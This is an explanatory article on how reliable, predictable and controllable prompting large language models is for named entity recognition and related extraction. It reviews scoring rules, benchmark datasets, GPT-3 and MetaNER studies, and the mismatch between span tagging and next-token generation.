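# Is in-context learning reliable and controllable enough for named entity recognition and other structured extraction?

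## What is named entity recognition by prompting, and how is it scored?

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the stretches of text that name things of chosen kinds, and labelling each with its kind. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrate it with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which names an organisation, a person and a location. Companies and researchers use NER to pull drug names out of medical papers, find the parties to a contract, or turn news stories into database entries. The task took shape in the 1990s at the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. For most of the time since then, doing it well meant training a model on thousands of hand-labelled sentences. With a large language model, a user can instead describe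 the task in plain words, add a few worked examples, and paste in the text. This is cheap and quick, but researchers have argued since 2022 that it is poorly suited to exact extraction.

For each entity, a model must identify the span, a continuous stretch of text with an exact start and end, and the entity type, one of the fixed categories the task allows, such as person or disease. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, call these entity identification and entity typing. A model can get either one right and the other wrong.

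Ordinary English doesn't settle whether "defender" is part of a footballer's name, or whether "French" is a name at all. The people who build a dataset decide this in annotation guidelines, which are written rules for human labellers on what counts as an entity, where it ends and which type it gets. The rules differ between datasets, and even within one. Ashok and Lipton point out in *PromptNER* (2023) that one collection counts "deep learning" as an entity in texts about artificial intelligence but does not count "polling" in texts about politics, though both are methods of a discipline.

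Other structured extraction tasks closely resemble NER. Relation extraction identifies how two entities relate. For example, Xu and colleagues derive the triple (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple) from "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple". Under the strictest version of the task, the relation, both spans and both types must all be correct, so an NER mistake makes the relation wrong too. Slot filling extracts the fields of a request from a sentence, such as the cuisine and the neighbourhood in a question about restaurants. It is close enough to NER that one system compared in *CrossNER* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) handles both tasks by first detecting the spans and then sorting them into categories.

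### Tagging the tokens, or writing the answer out

The older method uses an encoder, a model such as BERT that reads text in both directions and can label every token (a word or part of one). In BIO tagging, B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a token inside one, and O marks a token outside all entities. Each B and I also includes the entity's type. For example, a football report in one widely used dataset contains the words "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma" (the odd spelling is the dataset's). Inter gets B-organisation, French gets B-miscellaneous, Joceyln gets B-person, Angloma gets I-person, and the other five words get O. Without the B tag, the names of two people in a row would look like one name. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's files use B only in that situation and I for all other entity tokens, but it is now usual to start every entity with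 B.

BERT's developers first trained it on plain text. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as picking 15% of the tokens at random, blanking out most of them, and training the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains the model's weights further on labelled examples of the task, with a small added layer that gives every possible tag a score at each token. With four entity types, there are nine possible tags. The probability of a tag is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all nine scores, and training raises the probability of the correct tag.

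Fine-tuning a tagger takes little computing time. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned BERT on about 14,000 news sentences in five passes of 34 seconds each, on a single graphics card. Labelling the sentences takes much more effort. The tagger gives each token of the input exactly one tag, so it cannot return a name that is absent from the text or a type that nobody defined. But it also cannot mark an entity inside another entity, such as the protein "PU.1" within the DNA site "myeloid PU.1 binding site", an example from Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*. Adding a new entity type requires more labelling and another round of training.

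Prompting normally uses a decoder, a model such as GPT that produces text one token at a time from left to right. Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of unlabeled text through the model and adjust its weights to make each actual next token more probable given everything before it. The model's weights come to encode a great deal of knowledge, such as that Inter is a football club, because this makes it easier to predict how a sentence about Inter continues. A model with only pre-training merely continues text, and may well follow an instruction with a second instruction. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on written requests paired with good responses, and the model then tends to carry out requests.

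In-context learning means getting a model to do a task from instructions and examples in its input, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues set it out formally for NER. Let I be the instruction, D a set of k demonstrations (worked examples, each an input with its correct output), and x the new text. The prompt is I, then the k demonstrations, then x, and the ideal answer is the output y that maximises

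P(y | I, D, x).

A decoder builds y piece by piece, so Xu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its m tokens:

P(y | I, D, x) = P(y₁ | I, D, x) × P(y₂ | I, D, x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | I, D, x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the tokens already written, mistakes included. Prompting with no demonstrations (k = 0) goes by the name zero-shot, with a handful few-shot, and with about a hundred or more many-shot. Here is a complete few-shot prompt, modelled loosely on the one that Zhang and colleagues used:

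```
Mark every named entity in the last sentence below. Copy the
sentence word for word and put each entity between tags that
give its type. The types are person, organisation, location and
miscellaneous (any other name, including adjectives such as
"Italian"). If there is nothing to mark, copy the sentence as it is.

Sentence: U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad.
Marked: <organisation>U.N.</organisation> official
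<person>Ekeus</person> heads for <location>Baghdad</location>.

Sentence: The match starts at noon.
Marked: The match starts at noon.

Sentence: Inter will be without suspended French defender
Joceyln Angloma.
Marked:
```

A good response repeats the last sentence with three pairs of tags added, and a few lines of code convert the tags into spans and types. Inline tags are one of several possible output formats. The second demonstration is a null example, an input with nothing to extract. Without it, every demonstration would contain an entity, which could lead the model to tag something in every input. The user can add a type by editing one line of the prompt. But nothing in this procedure forces the decoder to copy the sentence exactly, close its tags, or use only the four types.

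### Scoring by exact match

Precision is the share of the entities a model returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the entities in the correct answer that the model returned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The usual score in NER research is exact-match micro-F1, which papers mostly report out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. An extractor with perfect precision that finds one entity in ten has an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.55. "Micro" means that the scorer pools the entities of all sentences and types before dividing, so common types weigh more than rare ones. "Exact-match" means that an entity counts as correct only if it matches the reference in both span and type, a rule set by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder.

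The correct answer for the football sentence has three entities: Inter/organisation, French/miscellaneous and Joceyln Angloma/person. Suppose a model returns Inter/location, French/miscellaneous and "defender Joceyln Angloma"/person. Under the rule, only French/miscellaneous is correct, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of the three entities in the reference, so recall is also 1/3, and so is F1.

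Most readers would call that answer more than one-third right. Exact match is harsh because it counts a near miss as two errors, a wrong entity returned and a right entity missed. If the model had left out the footballer, precision would have been 1/2 and recall 1/3, for an F1 of 0.4, which is higher than its score for returning the name with one extra word.

Relaxed matching gives credit for near misses. It comes in several versions, and the same answer can score anything from 1/3 to full marks (precision, recall and F1 coincide here under each rule):

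| What counts as correct | Inter | French | Angloma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span and right type | no | yes | no | 1/3 |
| Overlapping span and right type | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |
| Exact span, any type | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| Overlapping span, any type | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |

Counting correct tokens would be even more lenient and close to useless, because the model's answer gets six of the nine words right and a model that returned nothing would get five.

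The choice of scoring rule can affect F1 more than any other difference between two systems. Zhan and colleagues had eight fine-tuned models report each entity with the character positions where it starts and ends. On English news, the same outputs averaged an F1 of 61.62 when the positions had to be correct and 92.41 when only the wording and type did. Which rule is fair depends on how the output will be used. A person skimming search results will not mind the extra word in "defender Joceyln Angloma", but a program that looks up that string in a table of players will find no match. When names are blacked out in a medical record, removing an extra word does far less harm than missing a surname.

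### The datasets

Five collections of labelled text turn up again and again in experiments on prompting.

- CoNLL-2003, in its English part, consists of Reuters news stories from 1996, with 14,987 training sentences, 3,684 test sentences and four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous.
- WNUT 2017 covers names that are rare or new, in tweets and online comments; Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, used six types and threw out any test text containing a name from the training data.
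- NCBI-disease has a single type and comes from biomedicine: according to *NCBI disease corpus* (2014), it holds 6,892 mentions of diseases in 793 abstracts from PubMed, the index of medical literature.
- BC5CDR, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *BioCreative V CDR task corpus*, introduced, marks 12,850 mentions of diseases and 15,935 of chemicals in 1,500 PubMed articles.
- CrossNER takes Wikipedia sentences from politics, natural science, music, literature and artificial intelligence, with only 100 or 200 training sentences for each field and specialised types, so that a politician must get the label "politician" and never "person".

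An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. The best of sixteen systems reached 88.76 on English CoNLL-2003 in the original competition, while the best of seven reached 41.86 on WNUT 2017. For WNUT 2017, Derczynski and colleagues also reported a second F1 that counts each distinct pair of name and type only once. The usual F1 counts every occurrence, so a system that always recognises "London" does very well on texts that mention London often. Small differences between scores may also not be meaningful. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder resampled the CoNLL-2003 test sentences 250 times for each system and estimated a margin of 0.7 points either side of the winning score, so the runner-up's 88.31 was not significantly different.

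Human annotators don't always agree on the reference answers. Two annotators with medical training labelled each BC5CDR article independently, and Li and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of annotations both had made by the number at least one had made. Agreement was 87% for diseases and 96% for chemicals. Of the disagreements over diseases, 28% were about boundaries, such as whether the disease in "rosaceiform dermatitis" is both words or just the second. The 87% agreement on diseases is equivalent to an F1 of about 93. This is only a rough guide to human performance. Agreement also required choosing the same entry in a medical vocabulary, which lowers the figure, and the annotators started from a program's suggestions, which probably raises it.

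### Reliability, predictability and controllability

An F1 score measures how often a model was right on one test set with one prompt. Anyone who plans to use a prompt on new text needs to know more than that, and the doubts about prompting concern three separate properties.

A method is reliable if its performance stays close to the measured level across inputs, prompts and runs. The football prompt above would be unreliable if it yielded "Joceyln Angloma" on two runs and "defender Joceyln Angloma" on a third when only the order of the demonstrations changed. To reduce this kind of variation, Zhang and colleagues took the sentences on which the model's confidence was lowest and collected three answers for each, with the demonstrations in different orders. They kept a span only if at least two answers contained it.

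Predictability is being able to foresee performance on a new prompt, entity type or domain before testing it. In the same experiments, ten randomly chosen demonstrations raised the F1 of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o by 13.1 points on the news dataset CoNLL-2003, from 67.5 to 80.6. Ten demonstrations raised it by only 4.6 points on the social media dataset WNUT 2017, from 47.9 to 52.5. Someone who had seen only the news result would have greatly overestimated the gain on social media.

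Controllability means that changing the instruction changes the output as intended and in no other way. Zhan and colleagues defined "miscellaneous" in their prompt as including adjectives derived from names, which is the CoNLL-2003 rule. Their model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, still labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location. This is only one word, but the model got it wrong even though it had also been fine-tuned on about 14,000 sentences labelled under the same rule. The model's F1 on the dataset was 93.85, higher than any encoder's in the comparison.

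## Where did the doubts about prompting come from?

GPT-3, a decoder that OpenAI released in 2020, made in-context learning famous. It had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and given a handful of demonstrations it could compete with fully trained systems at translation, question answering and several other tasks. This appealed especially to biomedical researchers, who need experts to label their data and keep needing new entity types for new projects. But hardly anyone had tested GPT-3 on extraction. Two studies then made the case against using it that way. The first compared GPT-3 with small fine-tuned models on biomedical text, and the second made a more general criticism and proposed a remedy.

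### GPT-3 against small encoders

A laboratory with 100 labelled sentences can use them as demonstrations for GPT-3 or to fine-tune a small encoder. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) compared the two options for information extraction (IE). It used three encoders: RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained on general text, and BioBERT-large and PubMedBERT-base, both trained on PubMed articles. The largest has about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The study tested them on the diseases and chemicals in BC5CDR, as separate datasets, and on NCBI-disease and two collections of gene names, JNLPBA and BC2GM. For each dataset, the researchers drew three different training sets of 100 sentences, repeated the whole comparison on each, and averaged the results over at most 1,000 test sentences.

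| Dataset | GPT-3, prompted | Best of the three encoders |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| NCBI-disease | 51.4 | 68.0 |
| JNLPBA | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 43.6 | 67.7 |
| BC2GM | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Average F1 | 51.5 | 68.2 |

The other two encoders averaged 67.1 and 67.2, and GPT-3 came last on every dataset. Enlarging the training set for BC5CDR diseases to 200 and then 500 sentences improved GPT-3 and the encoders at about the same rate, so GPT-3 didn't catch up.

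Prompting GPT-3 consistently gave worse results than fine-tuning, but GPT-3's F1 varied little across the three training sets. Its standard deviation was between 0.3 and 2.7 points, depending on the dataset, while BioBERT's reached 8.7 on NCBI-disease. Three training sets are too few to say much about reliability, but these results are no evidence that prompting was less reliable than fine-tuning.

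The comparison followed the rule of "true few-shot" learning, in which every choice, including the wording of the prompt, must rest on the few training examples alone. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) had objected that researchers often tried out prompts on a large labelled set, kept the best one, and then described the result as learning from five or ten examples. Anyone who has that large set could train on it instead. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts for a fact-retrieval task using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompt.

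Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues applied the rule to both GPT-3 and the encoders. They wrote eight versions of each NER prompt for GPT-3, varying whether it opened with an instruction such as "List the diseases mentioned in the following sentences", whether it introduced the text as a sentence or as an excerpt from a scientific article, and whether it gave five or ten demonstrations. To choose a version, they tested each one on every one of the 100 training sentences, with demonstrations drawn from the other 99, and kept the one with the best overall score. They chose the encoders' training settings by a similar procedure. Eight versions is a small number, and they concede that a wider search might have narrowed the gap, but their budget was limited and the GPT-3 experiments already cost about $1,500.

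Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also gave GPT-3 demonstrations chosen for each input, using a method from *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). An encoder turns every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar sentences have vectors close together. The training sentences nearest to the new one then go into the prompt. In the 2021 paper, GPT-3 got 46% of 100 general-knowledge questions right with the ten nearest training questions in its prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues applied the method to extraction.

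The second aid was a logit bias. GPT-3 wrote its answer as a list of names, and it could list a disease that the sentence did not mention. Like the BERT tagger, a decoder turns scores, called logits, into probabilities through exponentials. The researchers added 10 to the logit of every token in the input sentence, and also to the separator between names and the line break that ends the list. This multiplied each of those tokens' odds against any token without the bias by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so GPT-3 rarely strayed from the words of the sentence. It could still combine those words into a name that was not a continuous stretch of the text, such as "breast cancer" from "breast and ovarian cancer". A final step therefore deleted any name that did not match a span in the sentence.

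To see how much each aid contributed, they removed them one at a time and scored the results on 250 sentences from BC5CDR, looking for diseases:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids | 42.5 | 50.9 | 46.3 |
| No retrieval of similar demonstrations | 42.7 | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| No logit bias | 66.7 | 31.3 | 42.6 |
| Neither | 60.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |

Retrieval added only one point of F1, probably because disease names are so varied that 100 sentences rarely include a close match. The logit bias added 3.7 points; it raised recall but greatly lowered precision. Without the bias, GPT-3 often wrote names that were not in the sentence. The final step deleted them, which left few wrong answers but also few right ones. With the bias, GPT-3 produced more spans that occurred in the text, but many of them were not diseases. A user who wants a short list of dependable findings would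 do better without the bias, even though the bias raises F1.

Even the balance between precision and recall changed from one set of sentences to another. On the 250 sentences, the version with both aids had higher recall than precision, but on the main test its precision was 57.9 and its recall was 35.0. Its F1 differed by less than three points between the two sets.

### Sentences with nothing to extract

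Up to half of the sentences in BC5CDR mention no disease, so the right answer for them is an empty list. Earlier experiments had mostly avoided these null examples. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed the null examples from the dataset, GPT-3's F1 rose from 43.6 to 59.8 while RoBERTa's rose only from 67.7 to 70.4, which closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

Almost all of GPT-3's improvement was in recall, which rose from 35.0 to 59.3. Removing sentences without diseases from the test set cannot raise recall, because they contain no diseases to miss. The improvement must have come from removing these null examples from the demonstrations in the prompts. With them included, GPT-3 missed more of the diseases in sentences that did contain them.

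A smaller experiment isolated the effect. The researchers started with a prompt of two randomly chosen demonstrations, one with a disease and one without, and measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to an empty answer. Then they added a second demonstration without a disease. Averaged over three such prompts, the probability of an empty answer rose from 19.4% to 49.1% for sentences that had no disease, and from 15.8% to 40.9% for sentences that did have one.

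The extra null demonstration made GPT-3 more likely to return nothing for any sentence, whether or not it mentioned a disease. Suppose that half the sentences mention no disease and that GPT-3 answers in proportion to these probabilities. An empty answer would then be right about 55% of the time with either prompt, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is a clear failure of controllability because the extra demonstration had a strong effect in the intended direction, but the effect applied almost equally to the sentences it should have left alone.

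*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar bias in other tasks. It found that GPT-3 was biased towards the most frequent answer in the prompt and towards the most recent one. An empty list is also an answer, so repeating it in the prompt makes it more likely. A BIO tagger can't give an empty result as a single answer, because it labels each token separately and outputs no entities only when every label is O.

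In relation extraction, GPT-3 made the opposite mistake. One dataset, DDI, labels pairs of drugs in a sentence with one of four kinds of interaction or "none". GPT-3 hardly ever chose "none", and its precision was 9.6. For example, it reported an interaction in a sentence that only lists several drugs as strong inhibitors of the same enzyme that "would be expected to behave similarly". The researchers deleted a few words at a time to find out which ones affected the answer. GPT-3's wrong answer depended on the phrase about behaving similarly, while RoBERTa's correct answer depended on the words that introduce the list of examples.

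The training data made this harder for every model. It contained equal numbers of each label, whereas most pairs in the test data had no interaction, and even RoBERTa's precision was only 25.5. A correction from Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-3's F1 slightly, from 23.6 to 26.1 on a validation sample. It runs the prompt with "N/A" in place of the real input, records each label's probability, and rescales the model's later answers so that no label is favored from the start.

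It was unclear how far these results applied beyond one model and one field. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suspected that null examples were a general problem for extraction by prompting, but they left open whether these examples, the specialised biomedical text, or something else caused the results.

Two months later, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) reported a contrary result on hospital notes. It used a version of GPT-3 that had been instruction-tuned, while the earlier study used one that had only been pre-trained. With one demonstration, the tuned model listed the medications in a note with 92% precision and 90% recall, compared with 67% and 73% for ScispaCy, a ready-made tool for biomedical text. However, the comparison systems were weaker than those in the earlier study, because none of the systems that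 GPT-3 beat at medication extraction had been trained on labelled sentences from the same collection.

Part of the disagreement was also about what to count as correct. Agrawal and colleagues used the tuned GPT-3, with no demonstrations, to extract the treatments from abstracts of clinical trials. Its token-level F1 was 61, compared with 69 for a PubMedBERT tagger trained on 4,800 labelled abstracts. But when they checked by hand whether the output identified the treatment groups that a trial had compared, GPT-3 was right for 17 of 20 abstracts and PubMedBERT for 7. GPT-3 often found the right information but did not return the exact span. Many of its token errors came from details of the annotation guidelines, such as whether to include the dose. In another task it wrote the equivalent of "6 weeks" where the guidelines required "for 6 weeks".

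The tuned GPT-3 also handled null examples differently, returning too much where the untuned model had returned too little. When a note contained two active medications and no discontinued ones, and the prompt asked for discontinued medications, "if any", the model usually listed one or both of the active ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that instruction tuning caused the reversal, but over-extraction is now the more familiar complaint. *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) describes it as a general tendency of large language models and adds a second request in which the model checks each entity it has found.

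### "Not always controllable or predictable"

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave three general reasons for doubt in *Learning In-context Learning for Named Entity Recognition*. First, they wrote that in-context learning in large models is "not always controllable or predictable". Second, classification and question answering resemble pre-training because the answers are ordinary text, but NER requires "span extraction and type specification". Third, they cited Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues as having shown that language models are not well suited to NER in context.

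These reasons are not equally well supported. The first came with neither a citation nor a test. Chen and colleagues never changed an instruction to see whether the output changed accordingly, so they did not examine controllability. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the spread between runs would have been direct evidence about reliability, but they published only the averages. The second reason is a plausible argument about mechanism. The third reason overstates the earlier study, which tested one language model in one field and left the cause uncertain.

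Chen and colleagues could have cited good existing evidence of instability here. Zhao and colleagues had found that a small GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same four demonstrations. But judging reviews is classification, which Chen and colleagues considered a good match for pre-training. In-context learning can therefore be unstable even on tasks that suit it, so the claim that NER suits it badly needs other evidence.

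Their results do show that accuracy was hard to predict from a model's size or its score in another domain. They prompted nine models, all without instruction tuning, on CoNLL-2003, WNUT 2017, NCBI-disease and SEC-filings, a dataset of financial documents. They tested each dataset with one demonstration per entity type (one-shot) and with five (five-shot). The table gives the five-shot F1 for news and finance, and the average over all eight tests.

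| Model | Parameters | News (CoNLL-2003) | Finance (SEC-filings) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-v1.1-large | 0.77 billion | 44.9 | 53.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.5 billion | 39.6 | 57.1 | 34.9 |
| T5-xl | 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 50.1 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| T5-xxl | 11 billion | 46.1 | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| OPT-13B | 13 billion | 51.7 | 43.1 | 37.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 58.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
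| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 44.8 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 53.9 | 47.0 | 38.4 |

OPT-30B had a lower average score than OPT-13B, and among the three T5 models, the larger ones did worse. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between size and average score is about 0.4, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. GPT2-xl was the worst of the nine on news and the best on finance, where it beat a model more than forty times its size. Adding demonstrations did not reliably help either. Going from one demonstration per entity type to five improved every model on news, by up to 10 points, but on WNUT 2017 the largest gain was 2.2 points and three models got slightly worse.

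This is fair evidence that the scores are unpredictable, although comparisons across model families cannot isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in design and training data. Comparisons within the OPT and T5 families isolate it better, and size didn't predict the scores there either.

### MetaNER, a model trained to learn from demonstrations

Chen and colleagues built a model called MetaNER on the idea that further training might teach a model to extract entities from a prompt if pre-training does not. They started from T5-v1.1-large, the smallest model in the table. Its encoder reads the prompt, and its decoder writes the answer as a list of statements such as "COVID-19 is disease".

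The training data came from Wikipedia. Many names there link to entries in the database Wikidata, which record what kind of thing each name refers to. This provided 55 million labelled passages and 2,046 entity types without any human annotation. The researchers used part of this material to build 5 million training prompts, each with an instruction that lists the types, a set of demonstrations, and a new text. They included some texts that contained none of the listed types, so that MetaNER was also trained on null examples.

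Training reduced the sum of two losses, which are measures of error. The extraction loss, which is standard for a decoder, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it falls as that probability rises.

The meta-function loss is the new idea. Chen and colleagues think of a language model as a function that takes an instruction and demonstrations and returns an extractor, which is itself a function from text to entities. Nobody knows what the perfect extractor for a given set of demonstrations would be, so they use a fine-tuned model as a stand-in. The aim is for reading the demonstrations to have the same effect on the model as training on them. Let I be the instruction, D the demonstrations and T the text. For each practice prompt, the procedure is:

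1. The encoder reads I, D and T and produces a vector for every token. The vectors for the m tokens of I and T are F₁, …, Fₘ.
2. A copy of the model takes one step of fine-tuning on D.
3. The copy's encoder reads I and T, without D, and produces its own vectors F′₁, …, F′ₘ.
4. The loss is the average distance between the two sets of vectors, and training adjusts the original model to make it smaller:

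L_meta = (‖F₁ − F′₁‖ + … + ‖Fₘ − F′ₘ‖) / m.

The total loss is α × L_meta + L_extraction, where the number α sets how much the first part counts.

The researchers took two further measures to make MetaNER rely on the demonstrations. One was type anonymisation, which gave each type name in the practice prompts an 80% chance of being replaced by an arbitrary label such as "type 14". A model can interpret "disease" using what it has already learned about diseases, but it can get the meaning of "type 14" only from the demonstrations.

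The other is pseudo-extraction, which creates practice prompts from unlabelled text. One example uses a remark about a film that includes the words "I really like it". The researchers declare "like" to be an entity of type 14 and blank it out in the demonstration. The new text is "I do not like it", and the correct answer is that "like" is type 14. To find it, the model has to match the words around the blank with those around a word in the new text. These prompts are artificial, but the supply is nearly unlimited and they give the model continued practice with ordinary language.

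MetaNER averaged 47.6 over the eight tests. The best of the other language models, GPT-NeoX, averaged 43.9 despite being 26 times larger. The same T5 model that became MetaNER had averaged 36.8 before the extra training. But GPT-NeoX beat MetaNER on WNUT 2017 with one demonstration per type, and GPT2-xl beat it on finance with five.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the model, removing one component at a time, and tested each version with five demonstrations per type. Without the meta-function loss, F1 fell from 43.8 to 36.3 on diseases but only from 64.3 to 62.8 on news. Removing pseudo-extraction had a similar effect, with F1 falling to 35.7 on diseases and 63.8 on news. Without anonymisation, the scores were 40.5 and 61.9. Ordinary extraction training therefore probably accounts for most of MetaNER's advantage on news. The more elaborate parts of the training helped more on diseases,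 which are further from the encyclopaedia text it used.

The results support the second of the three reasons, that ordinary pre-training gives a model too little practice at NER. They provide much less evidence about the first. Chen and colleagues describe their training as a controllable and predictable way to add the ability, but they measured only accuracy. MetaNER's five-shot scores still ranged from 36.5 on WNUT 2017 to 63.5 on news.

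Fine-tuning continued to beat prompting, even for MetaNER. With five examples per type, fine-tuning MetaNER on them gave 72.7 on news and 47.3 on WNUT 2017, while putting them in the prompt gave 63.5 and 36.5. This advantage depended on MetaNER's earlier extraction training, though. BERT-large, fine-tuned on one example per type, scored only 14.7 on news, where GPT-NeoX reached 52.7 by prompting. With five examples, BERT-large was still behind GPT-NeoX, at 52.4 against 58.1. The encoders in the 2022 study had 100 labelled sentences, which is evidently enough for ordinary fine-tuning to work. Ma, Cao and colleagues (December 2023) stated the doubts about prompting in their title, *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, and recommended language models only for rechecking difficult cases.

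All of these language models are long out of date. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 model that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had tested, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. GPT-3's successors are much better at the same tasks. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) reports an F1 of 88.6 on the chemicals in BC5CDR with no demonstrations and 69.1 on NCBI-disease with five, compared with GPT-3's 73.0 and 51.4. GPT-5's scores are roughly level with the 87.3 and 68.0 reported in 2022 for PubMedBERT, which has 100 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 100 sentences.

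## Why does marking spans fit poorly with next-token prediction?

Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-training gives a model too little practice at marking spans, but they didn't set out how a tagger's computation differs from a generator's. Let the tokens of the text be x₁, …, xₙ. For every token i, a BERT tagger computes

p(tagᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ).

Each of these n results corresponds to a known position in the text, so a few lines of code can convert them into spans. A decoder that lists the entities it finds computes p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) for each token yⱼ of its own answer, and these probabilities don't correspond to positions in the original text. A separate program has to search the text for each listed name to find its span. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) states that generative models "have no explicit mechanism to refer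 to their input".

This doesn't make generation weaker in principle. By the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole answers, including that of a perfect tagger. A decoder could write one tag per token and let each tag depend on the earlier ones. A simple BERT tagger scores each tag separately, so it can make the mistake of putting an I straight after an O. The difficulties come from the usual form of the answer, a list of names, and from the way decoders process text.

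### What a list of names leaves out

In "Washington flew back to Washington", the first "Washington" is a person and the second is a place. A decoder might correctly list "Washington: person" and "Washington: location", but the list doesn't show which occurrence each label belongs to. A tagger doesn't have this problem because it tags each occurrence separately.

Semin and colleagues used an artificial task to measure how much accuracy models lose when they list matching strings without saying which occurrence they mean. They generated 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words and asked models to find a pattern in some places but not others, such as any word followed by "dry" unless "house" came before it. They measured F1 by overlapping characters, which is more lenient than exact match. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 48.5 when it listed only the strings and 86.5 when it also numbered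 each occurrence (first, second, and so on). On NER in thirteen languages, the same model scored 81.7 without the number and 81.6 with it. A plain list doesn't distinguish between occurrences of a repeated name, but this rarely matters in ordinary NER, where a name usually has the same type throughout a text and a program can label every occurrence alike.

Omissions are probably a more serious problem. A tagger gives every token a probability of O. If "Ekeus" gets O with a probability of 0.55, the tagger misses the name, but a user who wants high recall can see that probability and lower the threshold for tagging a name. A list has no entry for a name that the decoder left out. After each name, the decoder either writes another or ends the list, and if it ends the list too early, it omits every remaining name.

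A stylised example shows how this can add up. Suppose a text contains four entities, and before each one the decoder has a 0.9 chance of continuing the list correctly and a 0.1 chance of stopping. It reaches the first entity with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.9², and so on, so the expected number found is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.1.

Four separate decisions that each succeed with probability 0.9 would find 3.6 on average. The difference grows with the number of entities:

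| Entities in the text | Expected number found by a list that may stop | Expected number found by separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 18.0 |

However long the text, the list averages at most nine entities. With four entities, both methods have the same chance of a complete answer, 0.9⁴ or about 66%. But the list is empty one time in ten, while the separate decisions miss all four entities only one time in ten thousand.

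This is only an illustration, because a real decoder can compare the text with the list so far, so its chance of continuing isn't constant. Many programs always choose the most probable token, so a decoder that gave continuing a probability of 0.9 at every step would never stop early. For such programs, 0.9 has to mean the share of cases in which continuing is the more probable option. But the mechanism is real. An extra null demonstration raised GPT-3's probability of an empty answer for sentences that did mention a disease, which made the list more likely to stop before the first entry.

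The same entities can also be listed correctly in different orders, which splits the probability among several outputs. Four entities can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If a decoder divided all its probability equally among these correct lists, each would have a probability of only about 4%. The probability of the list it wrote would then be a poor guide to whether the entities were right. Demonstrations that always follow the order of the text reduce this problem, but a decoder that has skipped the second name and written the third can't then add the second without breaking the pattern.

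A decoder can make an error when the right answer has more than one spelling. Suppose it is filling in an organisation and gives "U.N." a probability of 0.35, "United Nations" 0.25 and the person's name "Ekeus" 0.40. The two correct spellings have a combined probability of 0.60, but the most probable single answer is "Ekeus", which is wrong. A tagger doesn't have to choose a spelling, and there is only one correct sequence of BIO tags for a given text and set of entities.

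Even a decoder that has identified the right name may not copy it exactly. Semin and colleagues describe models correcting typos, changing capitals and tidying up spaces. One of their test sentences had spaces around the hyphens in "Saint - Gaudens" and "Haute - Garonne". Llama-3.3-70B wrote both place names without the spaces, so the program could not match either to the text.

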